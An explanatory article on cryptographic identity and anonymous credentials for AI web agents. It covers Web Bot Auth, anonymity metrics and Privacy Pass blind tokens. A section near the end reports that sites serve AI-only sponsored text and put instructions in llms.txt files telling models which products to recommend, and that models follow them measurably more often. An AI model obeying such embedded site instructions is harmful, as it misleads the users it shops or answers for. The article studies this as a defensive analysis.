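# Anonymous credentials for AI agents: proving legitimacy without naming the vendor

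## Agents that sign with their vendor's name, and what the name gives away

An AI agent is software, driven by an AI model, that visits websites and acts on them for a person or an organisation. Many websites want proof that these agents are legitimate, and agents are beginning to provide it with a cryptographic signature that names their vendor, the company whose product they are. An alternative is an anonymous credential, a signed statement that lets an agent prove that someone has vetted it while revealing only that it belongs to some group of vetted agents. Cryptographers have studied such credentials since the 1980s, and the proposals to give them to AI agents date from 2025 and 2026. The open question is whether a website can hold an agent accountable for its behaviour while the agent remains indistinguishable from others in its group, so that the website cannot single it out and show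 it a page made for it.

A person asks an agent for a washing machine under 500 euros, and the agent requests a product page from a shop. If the agent offers no proof of identity, the shop sees a network address (the IP address), which often belongs to a cloud company and serves many of that company's customers. It also sees the User-Agent header, a line of text in which the visiting software describes itself, but any program can write anything there. From the request alone, the shop can only guess whether the visitor is a bot (any automated visitor) and, if so, whose.

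Suppose instead that the agent signs its request under Web Bot Auth, a scheme proposed in 2025 by Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web traffic for many sites. The shop then knows which vendor's agent sent the request, such as OpenAI's or Google's, before it sends back any of the page.

An anonymous credential also lets the shop verify, before it responds, that an agent has been vetted. The shop can't tell from the credential whether the agent is OpenAI's or Google's, but other traits of the traffic may still reveal the vendor.

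### What sites want to know

Bots cost sites money. *Web Bot Authentication Use Cases* (Needham and Craig, 2025) presented the BBC's position at a July 2025 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. About 23% of requests to the BBC's website came from bots, even though the site's robots.txt file, which lists what bots may fetch, disallowed them. The BBC was serving bots between 10 and 100 million pages a day, and some bots overwhelmed its smaller servers. It found the scale hard to assess because it could not identify bots accurately.

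The usual ways to identify an agent are by IP address, User-Agent header and reverse DNS (looking up which domain an address belongs to). In *Web Bot Auth*, the request that led to an IETF working group, Nottingham (2025) finds all three deficient. Blocking an IP address also blocks everyone else who uses it, now or later.

Whether a site needs a bot's name depends on why it wants to identify the bot. *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) describes several purposes. To stop a bot from flooding its servers, a site needs to recognise the behaviour but not who is behind it. To keep bots out of its visitor statistics, it needs to know only that a visitor is a bot. Lists of admitted or banned bots do imply an identity, and serving particular bots different content usually does too. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) adds liability,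 perhaps the most compelling reason to want a name, because if an agent overspends or buys the wrong thing, someone has to work out who should pay. Flanagan concludes that the different problems call for very different information, and that a site may not need to identify the agent at all.

Web Bot Auth gives every site the name, whatever the purpose.

### How Web Bot Auth works

The scheme uses digital signatures. A signer has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it gives to everyone. It signs a message by computing a short value from the message and the private key, which nobody without that key could feasibly produce. Anyone with the public key can check the value against the message, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed.

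Web Bot Auth also uses a hash, a function that turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same string, but nobody can feasibly find two inputs that share one. Working backwards from the string to the input is also infeasible, provided the input is hard to guess. (A hash of an email address hides little, since anyone can hash a list of addresses and compare.)

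Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, specify the protocol. For the washing-machine agent it runs as follows.

1. The vendor generates a key pair and keeps the private key where its agents can sign with it.
2. The vendor publishes the public key in a small file, the key directory, normally at a fixed path on a domain that it controls. Each key's label is a hash of the key itself, so a site can check the label against the key.
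3. When the agent requests the product page, it adds three headers. One gives the address of the directory. Another lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, the times at which the signature begins and ends, and the label of the key. The last holds the signature.
4. The shop, or a service such as Cloudflare that stands in front of it, fetches the directory over an encrypted connection, finds the key with the right label and checks the signature. It keeps a copy of the directory, so later visits need no fetch.

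The name the shop ends up with is the directory's address, not the key. A vendor can therefore replace its keys as often as it likes and sites will still recognise it. The designers wanted this continuity so that a site could tell it was dealing with the same party as before. The same continuity also lets a site build up a file on a vendor's agents and act on it at the next visit.

A valid signature must cover the shop's domain, but covering the rest of the request is optional, so someone who observes one signed request may be able to reuse the signature at that shop until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours; Cloudflare suggests about a minute, according to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026). The signature also doesn't show that the agent is benign or identify its operator, the party running it, which may not be the company that signs. Amazon's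 Bedrock AgentCore, which runs agents for other companies, signs all its browser traffic with one key, though Amazon plans keys for individual customers. Until then, a site can identify Amazon from the signature but not the customer.

Meunier and Major acknowledge that signing reduces anonymity, and write that for an agent that does not wish to identify itself "this is not the right choice of protocol".

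### Where the standard stands

In late 2026, vendors and sites are using a protocol that the IETF has taken on but not approved. Cloudflare published its proposal in May 2025 and was accepting signatures from verified bots by July. The IETF set up its working group that October, as the IETF's *WG Action* (2025) announced. The group's charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, gave April 2026 as the date for sending a finished specification to the IETF's steering group. The working group missed that date and did not adopt Meunier and Major's text as its own draft until 1 September 2026, according to the document history of the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026).

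Part of the delay reflects disagreement within the group. The IETF (2025) minutes of its November 2025 meeting in Montréal record Eric Rescorla, a long-standing author of internet security standards, defending anonymous browsing. He wanted to recast the problem as protecting sites from heavy traffic, without letting them discriminate between specific bots. Another participant, Kevin O'Connor, expected the work to have a negative effect overall. By July 2026, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) had worked out an alternative in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, a draft that would let bots authenticate without names. The IETF (2026) agenda for that month's meeting gave 40 minutes to the draft and 40 to the signature protocol.

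Vendors have adopted signing unevenly. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, while Google signs only some and tells sites to keep relying on address checks. Meta seems to have started around 12 October 2026. According to Rijo, Jérôme Segura of the bot-management company DataDome saw signatures on a small number of requests from Muse, Meta's personal agent, which shops for people from cloud servers and had not previously identified itself. Meta had announced nothing, and Segura inferred from the traffic that it was testing.

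Some sites want to know which customer is using an agent, as well as which vendor runs it. The working group's charter rules out authenticating the end user, and Meunier and Major warn against keys that belong to one human. But Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (November 2026) describes agents as intermediaries that hide the people behind them from the servers they visit. The same week, Rijo (2026) reported in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that sites can now use a "Hashed User ID" to act on a single account behind a shared agent. Such an ID can distinguish an agent's customers without naming them.

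### What a reliable name makes possible

Targeted content is a page that a site changes based on who it believes is visiting. A shop that wants to show one vendor's agents a higher price, or text written to sway that vendor's model, has to reach those agents and no one else. If the shop relies on IP addresses and guesses wrong, a human customer or a journalist sees the altered page. When agents sign, the shop doesn't have to guess. Meunier and Major include "providing different content to bots" among the uses of their protocol, and they say a site only has to recognise the directory address to do it.

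Sites already openly respond differently to known bots. On 1 July 2025, Cloudflare added signatures to its verified bots programme and opened a private trial of "pay per crawl", in which a crawler can receive HTTP status code 402 ("payment required") instead of the article a person would get. Rijo says the timing was no coincidence, because a site can't charge a crawler without knowing which crawler is making the request.

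Quiet changes to content are much harder to document than charges, which a crawler can see, and the evidence for them is thin. Nottingham calls current practice difficult to ascertain and relies on anecdotes, which suggest that sites more often remove or change content for bots they distrust than enrich it for bots they trust. The example is prices, which some sites consider commercially sensitive and don't want bots to have. This is far from showing that altered pages are common, but it does show that some sites have a reason to serve them, and a signature that names the vendor lets those sites choose whose agents receive them.

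Nottingham reports that some people defend this practice as a site's right to fit its speech to its audience, while others worry about the loss of transparency, especially when the site is powerful. Flanagan points out that different content can also be better, since a service that knows it is dealing with an agent could give it information in a more efficient form. A vendor can partly check for different treatment by sending a second, unsigned visitor that looks like an ordinary browser and comparing the two pages. However, this doubles the number of visits and requires the vendor to disguise its software, which is at odds with a scheme built for honest identification.

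The name also lets a site shut a visitor out altogether. Rescorla and Barnes give three examples of sites that might block bots acting in the public interest:

- Government sites might block bots that track the activity of law enforcement.
- Employment or housing sites might block bots that monitor them for discrimination.
- Shopping sites might block bots that compare prices.

They offer these as possibilities and document no incident, but the incentives are fairly clear, especially the shop's. Flanagan observes that an agent challenges some existing business models when it compares several sellers and completes the purchase without its user ever seeing an advertisement or an offer to upgrade. Noble (2026) makes a broader defense of automated access in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, calling automated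 access to public information a central value of a free and open internet.

For a housing discrimination monitor, being shown a clean set of listings may be worse than being blocked. The monitor can detect a block, but if a site recognises it and shows it clean listings, it will report that it found no discrimination. Its name also reveals more than that of a general-purpose agent. OpenAI's signature identifies the company whose product is visiting but not what the agent is there to do, whereas the signature of a bot that only tests landlords also reveals its task.

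### Proving membership without a name

To leave the name out and still give the site something it can rely on, a credential needs two more tools.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Suppose the washing-machine agent holds a signed statement that it has passed some check. If it showed the shop this statement, the shop would see the same signature at every visit and could recognise the agent by it. With a zero-knowledge proof, the agent convinces the shop that it holds a validly signed statement without showing it. Each proof looks different, so the shop can't use the proofs to link two visits. The formal guarantee is that someone who has never held the signed statement could simulate everything the shop sees in the exchange. The shop could run that simulation itself, so the exchange can't teach it anything more about the statement.

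That much anonymity creates a new problem. If no two visits match, one agent can come back a million times and pass for a million agents. A nullifier closes the gap. It is a one-time value, shown with the credential, that exposes a second use without identifying the user. A simple way to make one is to hash a long random secret *k*, fixed inside the signed statement, together with the name of the site and the current period:

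nullifier = H(*k*, site, period)

The zero-knowledge proof must also show that the agent computed this nullifier from the *k* in its statement. If the agent returns to the same shop in the same period to claim a second allowance of requests, it produces the same nullifier, and the shop refuses. At another shop or in the next period, the nullifier is different, and nobody can link it to the earlier one. Rescorla and Barnes also tie their nullifier to a domain name and a time window.

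The *attester* checks the agent, or the company behind it, against a policy. Rescorla and Barnes suggest requirements such as being a registered corporation or holding a domain name. The *issuer* holds the key that signs the credential, and may be the same organisation as the attester. The *site* decides whose credentials to accept, and checks them. Two related designs, PACT (Private Access Control Tokens) and MoLE (Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements), call the party that vouches for an agent an Anchor. They call the party that checks credentials for a site and sets the site's limits a Moderator, which is often the site itself.

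The attester usually knows which company it vetted, and the shop knows which pages a visitor requested. The cryptography must keep those two records from being matched, even if the attester and the shop share their data. This property is called unlinkability. In the basic arrangement, however, the shop learns which attester vouched for the visitor, so if that attester vouches for only one vendor, the shop can identify the vendor.

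## When a crowd protects an agent from altered content

A credential that reveals an agent's vendor may still hide which user sent the agent, so a credential can be only partly anonymous. The three facts that matter here are which user sent the agent, which vendor made it, and whether the visitor is an agent at all.

### What a credential can hide

Suppose OpenAI gave an anonymous credential to every customer who used its agent, and signed all of them with a key used for nothing else. When the washing-machine agent proved it held one, the shop couldn't tell which customer had sent it or whether it had visited before. But the shop would have to check the proof against OpenAI's public key, so it would know the vendor. And because OpenAI issued these credentials only for agents, the shop would also know that no person was looking at the page. This design would therefore help protect customers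 from being profiled by the shop, but not from text written to sway OpenAI's model.

To hide the vendor, several vendors have to share a crowd. In Anonymous Bot Authentication, Rescorla and Barnes have different companies' bots register with a common Anchor, and the site learns only that one of that Anchor's clients is visiting. (With issuer hiding, a site can also accept several Anchors without seeing which one vouched for the visitor.)

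A credential can hide that a visitor is an agent only if people carry the same credentials. *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) describes an agent that runs in or alongside a person's browser and presents that person's own credential, which doesn't show whether the person or the agent is acting. If the agent breaks the site's rules, the Moderator can reduce what the credential allows, so the person bears the consequences. The architecture also allows agents to have their own Anchors and credentials, in which case sites can tell them from people.

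| What the visitor shows | User | Vendor | That it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth signature | Hidden | Revealed | Revealed |
| Anonymous credential from a vendor to its own customers' agents | Hidden | Revealed | Revealed |
| Anonymous credential shared by several vendors' agents | Hidden | Hidden | Revealed |
| Anonymous credential shared by several vendors' agents and by people | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

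"Hidden" here means only that the signature or credential doesn't reveal the fact. How well a crowd hides the fact depends on who is in the crowd.

### How to measure a crowd

Such a crowd is usually called an anonymity set. *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig et al., 2013) defines it as a set of individuals with the same attributes, whom a particular observer can't tell apart. An agent can therefore be anonymous to the shop while the attester that vetted it knows who it is. The same document defines unlinkability as the observer's inability to tell, with enough confidence to be useful, whether two things are related, such as two visits, or the issue of a credential and its later use. *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization* (Pfitzmann and Hansen, 2010) defines this in terms of probability. Two messages from the same anonymity set are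 unlinkable if the observer's probability that they share a sender stays close to one divided by the number of senders.

These definitions fit hiding a user better than hiding a vendor. Pfitzmann and Hansen mention a variant in a footnote that suits vendors, in which the observer knows that someone belongs to a large set but can't tell whether they also belong to a smaller group inside it. For agents, the large set is everyone with an acceptable credential, and the smaller group is one vendor's agents. The same crowd can hide a user well and a vendor poorly. If a million people hold equally active credentials and 600,000 of them use the same vendor's agent, the shop has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing the person behind a visit and a 60% chance of guessing the vendor.

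The simplest measure of an anonymity set is its size, but size treats every member as equally likely. Serjantov and Danezis (2002), in *Towards an Information Theoretic Metric for Anonymity*, proposed a measure that takes the probabilities into account. It is the entropy of the observer's guess, in bits:

H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability that member *i* made the request, given everything the observer has seen. When the entropy is H bits, the observer is as uncertain as if 2ᴴ members were equally likely to have made it.

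Entropy can mislead too, as Tóth, Hornák and Vajda show in *Measuring Anonymity Revisited*. Twenty equally likely senders give an entropy of 4.32 bits, and so do 101 senders when one has a probability of 50% and the others have 0.5% each. An observer who always guesses the most likely sender is right 5% of the time in the first system and 50% of the time in the second. The paper recommends measuring the largest probability instead, because a user cares about the chance of being identified, not about how much work it would take to identify everyone. Limiting the largest probability also guarantees a minimum entropy (if no probability exceeds Θ, the entropy is at least −log₂ Θ), but high entropy doesn't guarantee that the largest probability is low.

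Applied to vendors, the three measures can rank the same crowds in opposite orders. The shares below are invented.

| Crowd | Vendors | Entropy | Equally likely vendors with the same entropy | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine vendors of equal size | 9 | 3.17 bits | 9 | 11% |
| One with 60%, eight with 5% each | 9 | 2.17 bits | 4.5 | 60% |
| One with 60%, 400 with 0.1% each | 401 | 4.43 bits | 21.5 | 60% |

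The crowd of 401 vendors looks best by size and entropy, but recruiting hundreds of small vendors protects only the small vendors. The dominant vendor is no better protected than in the second crowd, and a site that assumes every visitor comes from that vendor is right 60% of the time.

Schlesinger and colleagues suggest that client software makers could guard against small crowds by programming the software not to use a credential until enough other clients hold one. This would stop an early adopter from standing out, but the threshold would be based on the number of clients, not vendors, so a crowd that belonged almost entirely to one vendor would still meet it.

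A credential also can't make an agent more anonymous than it already was. Pfitzmann and Hansen distinguish what an observer knew beforehand from what it learns by watching, and even a perfect system can only stop the observer from learning more. If a shop already knows from market research that 60% of agents come from one vendor, it can still estimate a 60% chance that an agent with a perfect credential comes from that vendor.

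### Why a crowd might keep pages honest

The case for anonymous credentials as a defence against targeted content has four premises:

1. A site can tailor a page only to what it observes about the visitor.
2. The credential shows only that the visitor belongs to a set.
3. Altering the page for the whole set costs the site more than it gains.
4. Nothing else about the visit reveals the vendor.

If all four are true, a site has no profitable way to alter pages for one vendor's agents.

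The first premise is almost true by definition. If a site alters pages at random, the target's agents get an altered page no more often than anyone else. The second depends on the cryptography and on how the parties deploy it. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge, for instance, that a site can work out which Anchor a visitor used by changing which Anchors it accepts from one visitor to the next. The credential can't guarantee the fourth, because network addresses and the software's behaviour can still reveal the vendor. They can also reveal that the visitor is an agent. *A Whole New World* (2025) points out that agents often have much more uniform technical fingerprints than people's browsers do.

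The third premise is about money, and no proof system can guarantee it, because a site that can't see the vendor can still alter the page for everyone in the set and accept the losses.

### When altering every page stops paying

A simple model, offered only as an illustration, shows how the size of the target's share matters. Let *f* be the target vendor's share of visits from the crowd, *g* the site's gain when an altered page reaches one of the target's agents, and *L* its loss when the page reaches any other visitor. The loss might be a sale that falls through, or the chance that someone notices and complains. If the site alters the page for the whole crowd, its average profit per visit is

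*fg* − (1 − *f*)*L*

This is positive, and targeting pays, when

*f* > *L* / (*g* + *L*)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of gain to loss. If the loss from a wrongly altered page is four times the gain from a correctly targeted one (*g* = 1, *L* = 4), the threshold is 80%, and even a vendor with 60% of the crowd is safe. If the gain is four times the loss (*g* = 4, *L* = 1), the threshold falls to 20%.

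If only agents carry the credential, a vendor that accounts for 60% of agent traffic has an *f* of 60%, well above the 20% threshold. Over a thousand visits, the site gains 4 on each of the vendor's 600 and loses 1 on each of the other 400, for a profit of 2,000, so the vendor is still worth targeting even though it is nominally anonymous.

If people carry the same credential and agents make 5% of all visits, the vendor's share drops to 60% of 5%, or 3%. In a thousand visits, the site gains 4 on each of the vendor's 30 and loses 1 on each of the other 970, for a net loss of 850. Targeting would be worthwhile only if the gain per visit were more than 32 times the loss. In the agents-only crowd, the gain only had to exceed two thirds of the loss.

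Human visitors provide this protection, so it shrinks as agents make up more of the traffic. At the same threshold, the 60% vendor becomes worth targeting again once agents make more than a third of visits. Some sites may be close to that share. According to Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents*, the magazine's chief operating officer said it gets more bot traffic than human traffic on most days. Many of those bots are presumably crawlers collecting pages in bulk, with no reason to carry a person's credential, but a site like this still has fewer people for an agent to hide among.

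The model can treat each visit as a separate decision because visits are unlinkable. Suppose a shop notices a trait that is twice as common among the target's agents as among other visitors. This clue raises its estimate that the visitor is one of the target's agents from 3% to about 6%, still well below the threshold for targeting. If the shop could link four visits and saw an independent clue of the same strength each time, its estimate would reach 33%, enough to make targeting worthwhile. A large crowd is therefore not enough if the site can recognise returning visitors.

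The model also assumes the same loss for every unintended visitor who gets the altered page, which is unlikely. When a site showed search engines a doctored page, the person who clicked on the result could see that something was wrong. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) observes that an agent's user usually sees only the agent's answer. Nobody may notice an altered page as a result. If the loss on another vendor's agent is only 0.1 and the gain is still 4, the threshold in an agents-only crowd falls to 2.4%, and a vendor with 3% of agent traffic becomes worth targeting. A crowd of people protects an agent better because it is larger and its members can notice a strange page.

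### What sites do to agents now

Chen and colleagues provide the best available measurement of how sites treat agents. In October 2026 they requested pages from 4,705 popular sites, first as Chrome and then under fourteen other names, including those of OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Perplexity's agents, changing only the User-Agent header. They also fetched each page three times as Chrome to measure how much it varied on its own, and counted a page as altered only if it differed by more than that.

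| Name in the request | Sites that refused it | Sites that altered the page |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome again (the control) | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| A made-up research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Anthropic's Claude-User | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| Perplexity's Perplexity-User | 20.3% | 3.4% |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 4.6% |

Most altered pages were not aimed at AI agents in particular. A bot with an unfamiliar name got altered pages on 2.9% of sites, and using an AI name raised that share by 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points. Part of that increase was harmless. For example, some sites sent crawlers a finished page that a browser would have had to assemble. Refusals depended much more on the bot's name, but sites often treated AI companies as a group. Of the 1,522 sites that refused bots using at least one of eight AI names, 726 refused all eight.

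This is weak evidence that sites single out one vendor's agents today, and fairly strong evidence that they treat agents as a class. It doesn't establish the third premise. The sites saw only an unproven name, and many seem to have known it was unproven. Chen and colleagues had Anthropic's real fetcher request 180 pages that sites had refused to serve to their imitation of it, and it received 77% of them. The study would have missed most sites that show altered pages only to visitors whose identity they can verify, so the researchers treat their figures for altered content as a lower bound. Their method also compares text, so it would miss a changed image. Targeting a single vendor will become easier as more vendors sign their requests.

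Their results also show that a site can gain from altering what it serves to agents. They gave six open-weight models the versions of a page that a browser and the declared agent had received, and another model judged whether the answers differed in a way that mattered to the user. The share of answers that did was 61 to 78 percentage points higher than the page's ordinary variation would explain when the site had cut text, and 31 to 60 points higher when it had replaced text.

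Chen and colleagues conclude that agents need verifiable identity, since honest agents that can't prove their names lose access to a fifth or more of sites. Their data support the need for proof more clearly than the need for a name. Anthropic's fetcher may have got through because sites trust Anthropic, or because sites had some proof that it was not an impostor. An anonymous credential would prove that an agent had been vetted without naming its vendor, but nobody has yet tested whether sites would accept it as readily as a named one.

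### Text aimed at every agent

Hiding the vendor protects an agent only if the site loses something when its altered content reaches the wrong agents. Suppose a site adds a paragraph that influences any AI model and that no person will read. The loss *L* is then close to zero, which brings the threshold close to zero too, and the site profits however small the target's share is. It no longer has a particular target, because it gains from every agent that reads the paragraph.

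Time magazine has been selling something similar since the summer of 2026. It works with the advertising company Mobian to make text-only versions of its pages for AI systems, with advertisements written as questions and answers about a brand and labelled as sponsored. According to Digiday, Ally Bank was among the first buyers. Mobian's chief executive, Jonah Goodhart, explained the appeal: "When you influence ChatGPT, you're influencing potentially all of ChatGPT." MarTech's *Time’s AI-only ads may be marketing’s next frontier* reports that the advertisements go to systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and Perplexity. The clearest example of altered content that Chen and colleagues found was a news publisher's sponsored page, which went to every AI name they tried, and they cite a report about Time as the same case. If all those agents had carried one anonymous credential, Time could still have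 sold the same advertisements and shown them to the same readers.

Time does seem to make an exception for Google's search crawler, which gets the normal page. Digiday quotes a consultant's warning that AI companies might come to treat the advertisements as cloaking, the practice of showing search engines a different page from the one people see. API Evangelist (2026) notes that only Google has a history of punishing sites for showing its crawler a different page. In the model, *L* is large for that visitor. A crowd could therefore become safer by admitting a visitor whose operator punishes alterations. In the agents-only crowd above, if 1% of visits came from a crawler whose operator fined the site 50 times its gain from a successful alteration, the site would lose almost all its profit from altering content. This works only if the site can't recognise the crawler another way, and Google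 publishes its crawlers' network addresses.

Rescorla and Barnes list separate content for bots and for humans among the uses that Anonymous Bot Authentication supports, and they don't claim to prevent the targeting of agents as a class. Whether a site can serve them separate content in practice depends on whether an Anchor vouches for people as well as bots, and on whether the site can see which Anchor a visitor used. Rescorla and Barnes do want to avoid different content for specific bots, and they say the system is not generally useful for that. Nottingham had described sites as wanting to tailor content to bots "either selectively or overall", and the draft makes selective tailoring harder but still allows tailoring for bots overall.

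Putting agents and people in one crowd gives more protection. If Time couldn't tell an agent from a reader, it would have to show its question-and-answer advertisements to its readers too, or drop them. But this protection also fails when people don't mind the text meant for agents or don't see it. Chen and colleagues found 77 sites whose pages contained phrases typical of text addressed to AI systems, and 76 of them sent the same text to ordinary browsers. About 70 sites also gave AI models instructions in a public file called llms.txt, for example on how to describe the company or which of its products to recommend. The share of answers that followed such an instruction was about 7 percentage points higher when it was in the file than when it was removed. Warning the models that the text was untrusted hardly reduced the effect.

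Anonymity doesn't protect an agent from instructions that a site sends to every visitor, because the site doesn't need to know who is visiting. Comparing the agent's copy of the page with a browser's wouldn't help either, since the copies are identical. But if a site has to send its instructions to everyone, researchers and competitors can read them too, which they can't do with a page that only agents receive.

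The same reasoning applies to text that works on only one vendor's model. If other models and human readers ignore it, a site loses almost nothing by putting it on every page, and can add a second passage next to it for another vendor's model. A higher price, however, affects every buyer, so a shop that can't identify its target risks losing its other customers.

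## Single-use anonymous tokens: Privacy Pass and Private Access Tokens

A token is a signed string that an agent can use once. It is the simplest credential that shows a site only that its holder belongs to a group. An issuer signs a batch of tokens for the agent, which sends one with each request. If the issuer saw the tokens when signing them, it could keep copies and later work out, with the site's help, which agent used each one. Token systems prevent this with blind signatures, in which the issuer signs a string without seeing it.

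### Signing without seeing

The cryptographer David Chaum introduced blind signatures in 1983 for digital cash. A bank would sign coins that it could later recognise as genuine but couldn't trace to the customer who withdrew them. In a paper version, the customer would seal a slip inside an envelope lined with carbon paper, and the bank would sign the outside, copying its signature onto the slip.

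RSA, a widely used signature system, lends itself to this. An RSA public key consists of two numbers, *n* and *e*, and the private key is a third number, *d*. To sign a message *m*, the issuer raises it to the power *d* and keeps the remainder after dividing by *n* (written "mod *n*"). To check a signature, anyone can raise it to the power *e*, which undoes the power *d* and gives back *m*. With *n* = 3233, *e* = 17 and *d* = 2753, a blind signature on the message 65 works like this:

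1. The agent picks a random blinding factor, say 7, and computes 7¹⁷ mod 3233 = 2369. It multiplies the message by this number, 65 × 2369 mod 3233 = 2034, and sends 2034 to the issuer.
2. The issuer signs what it received, 2034²⁷⁵³ mod 3233 = 883, and returns 883.
3. The agent removes the blinding factor. Dividing by 7 here means multiplying by 462, because 7 × 462 = 3234, which leaves a remainder of 1. The result is 883 × 462 mod 3233 = 588.
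4. Anyone can check that 588¹⁷ mod 3233 = 65, so 588 is a valid signature on 65.

The trick works because the agent raised the blinding factor to the power 17 before sending it, and the issuer's signature undoes that power:

(*m* × *r*ᵉ)ᵈ = *m*ᵈ × *r* (mod *n*)

The agent is left with the signature it wanted, multiplied by a number *r* that only it knows.

Suppose the shop later gives the issuer the message 65 and the signature 588. The issuer has a record of signing 2034, but 2034 could equally have come from the message 1208 with a blinding factor of 2, or from any other usable message with some other factor. Every request in the issuer's records fits every token equally well, so more computing power wouldn't help the issuer match them.

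The small example is insecure, partly because anyone can factor 3233 into 61 × 53 and calculate the private key. Privacy Pass, the main token system in use, makes *n* 2,048 bits long, or 617 digits. But textbook RSA signatures can be forged at any key size. An attacker can choose a signature first, say 2, and compute 2¹⁷ mod 3233 = 1752, which makes 2 a valid signature on 1752 without the issuer's help. *RSA Blind Signatures* (Denis, Jacobs and Wood, 2023) addresses this by having the client hash the message and pad it into a fixed format before blinding it. A number computed backwards from a chosen signature will almost never have that format.

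Their specification also requires the issuer to use the signing key for nothing else, since it can't see what it signs and might otherwise approve a message that means something in another system. The issuer must check each signature before releasing it, because a miscalculated one can leak the private key. Messages that an issuer could guess need 32 random bytes in front, since a dishonest issuer could otherwise publish a malformed key and learn about them. Privacy Pass can omit these bytes because its messages already contain a random string.

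Denis and colleagues cite a proof by the cryptographer Anna Lysyanskaya that a client can't produce more signatures than it has obtained from the issuer. The proof assumes that a problem related to RSA is hard, which would no longer be true if someone built a large quantum computer. Whoever had that computer could forge tokens but still couldn't trace the ones that agents had already spent, because the blinding doesn't depend on that assumption.

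### Tokens that only the issuer can check

Privacy Pass has a second kind of token, based on an oblivious pseudorandom function. A pseudorandom function uses a secret key to turn an input into a random-looking output. In the oblivious version, the client supplies the input and the issuer supplies the key, but the client doesn't see the key and the issuer doesn't see the input or the output.

The agent first hashes the token's contents, *x*, to an element H(*x*) of a mathematical group in which raising to a power is easy and working out the power afterwards is infeasible. It then blinds this element with a random number *r*, and the issuer applies its private key *k*:

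H(*x*) → H(*x*)ʳ → H(*x*)ʳᵏ → H(*x*)ᵏ

The agent sends the issuer H(*x*)ʳ. The issuer returns H(*x*)ʳᵏ, and the agent removes *r* to get H(*x*)ᵏ. The token is *x* together with a hash of H(*x*)ᵏ.

An issuer could cheat by using a special *k* for one agent and later trying that key on each token it saw. *Oblivious Pseudorandom Functions (OPRFs) Using Prime-Order Groups*, by Davidson, Faz-Hernandez and colleagues, specifies the verifiable form of the function that Privacy Pass uses. In this form, the issuer sends a short zero-knowledge proof with each reply, and the agent checks it against the published public key to confirm that the issuer used the matching private key.

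These tokens are smaller than RSA tokens and take less computation to issue, but checking one means recomputing H(*x*)ᵏ, which requires the private key. A shop would have to ask the issuer to check each visitor's token or hold the issuer's key itself, which would also let it make tokens. That works for a company that issues tokens for its own sites, but blind RSA is better for agents that visit sites all over the web. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocols*, by Celi, Davidson and colleagues, notes that any site can accept an issuer's RSA tokens using only the public key, without the issuer's permission or knowledge.

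### How an agent gets and spends a token

The IETF published Privacy Pass in June 2024 as three documents, RFCs 9576 to 9578. *The Privacy Pass Architecture* (Davidson, Iyengar and Wood, 2024) sets out the roles of the client (here the agent), the attester, the issuer and the site. *The Privacy Pass HTTP Authentication Scheme* (Pauly, Valdez and Wood, 2024) defines the messages between client and site. The third document, by Celi and colleagues, covers how tokens are issued. If the washing-machine agent used the RSA version, the exchange would go as follows.

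1. The agent requests the product page, and the shop replies with a challenge that names a type of token and an issuer it trusts. The shop can restrict the token to itself or to a list of sites. It can also add a 32-byte value, the redemption context, that ties the token to a single visit or a period of time.
2. If the agent already holds a token that matches the challenge, it skips to step 5. Otherwise it goes to an attester that the issuer trusts and shows that it meets the policy, for example by logging in to an account.
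3. The agent generates a random 32-byte string, the nonce, and joins it to a hash of the challenge and the label of the issuer's key. It blinds the result and sends it to the issuer, usually through the attester.
4. The issuer signs the blinded message and returns it. The agent removes the blinding and checks the signature.
5. The agent requests the page again, with the token in a header.
6. The shop checks that the signature is valid, that the hash matches a challenge it made, and that nobody has spent a token with this nonce before. If all three checks succeed, it serves the page.

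The nonce acts as the nullifier, and two different tokens share nothing that would link them. The shop has to keep a list of the nonces of spent tokens. With an empty redemption context, all its servers must share that list until the issuer's key expires. If the context covers only one hour, the shop can start a new list every hour.

A context that is unique to one visit makes the list almost unnecessary, but it also prevents the agent from using tokens it obtained earlier. The agent has to fetch a new token during the visit, which takes time and makes the agent easier to trace.

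### What each party learns

| Party | What it sees | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The account or device, and which issuer the token will come from | The site, unless the issuer serves only one |
| Issuer | A blinded request that an attester has approved | The finished token and, in the basic protocols, the site |
| Site | The token, the issuer's name and the visitor's network address | The account or device, and which attester approved it |

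The issuer also shouldn't learn who the user is. That depends on the attester forwarding the request without identifying details, or on the agent hiding its network address from the issuer.

If all three parties pool their records, they still can't match a token to the request that produced it by comparing the numbers, but they may be able to by comparing the times. Suppose the shop sends a challenge with a unique context at noon, and the issuer signs exactly one token in the following second. When that token arrives at the shop, the shop and issuer know they dealt with the same agent, and the attester can identify the agent's account. If the issuer signed 10,000 tokens in that second, the timing reveals little. Pauly and colleagues recommend fetching tokens in advance partly because of this timing risk. A matching network address can also connect the records.

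An issuer could also mark an agent by giving it a public key that nobody else has. The signature on each of its tokens would still be blind, but the shop would see which key verified it. Davidson and colleagues therefore say clients should check that they all receive the same key.

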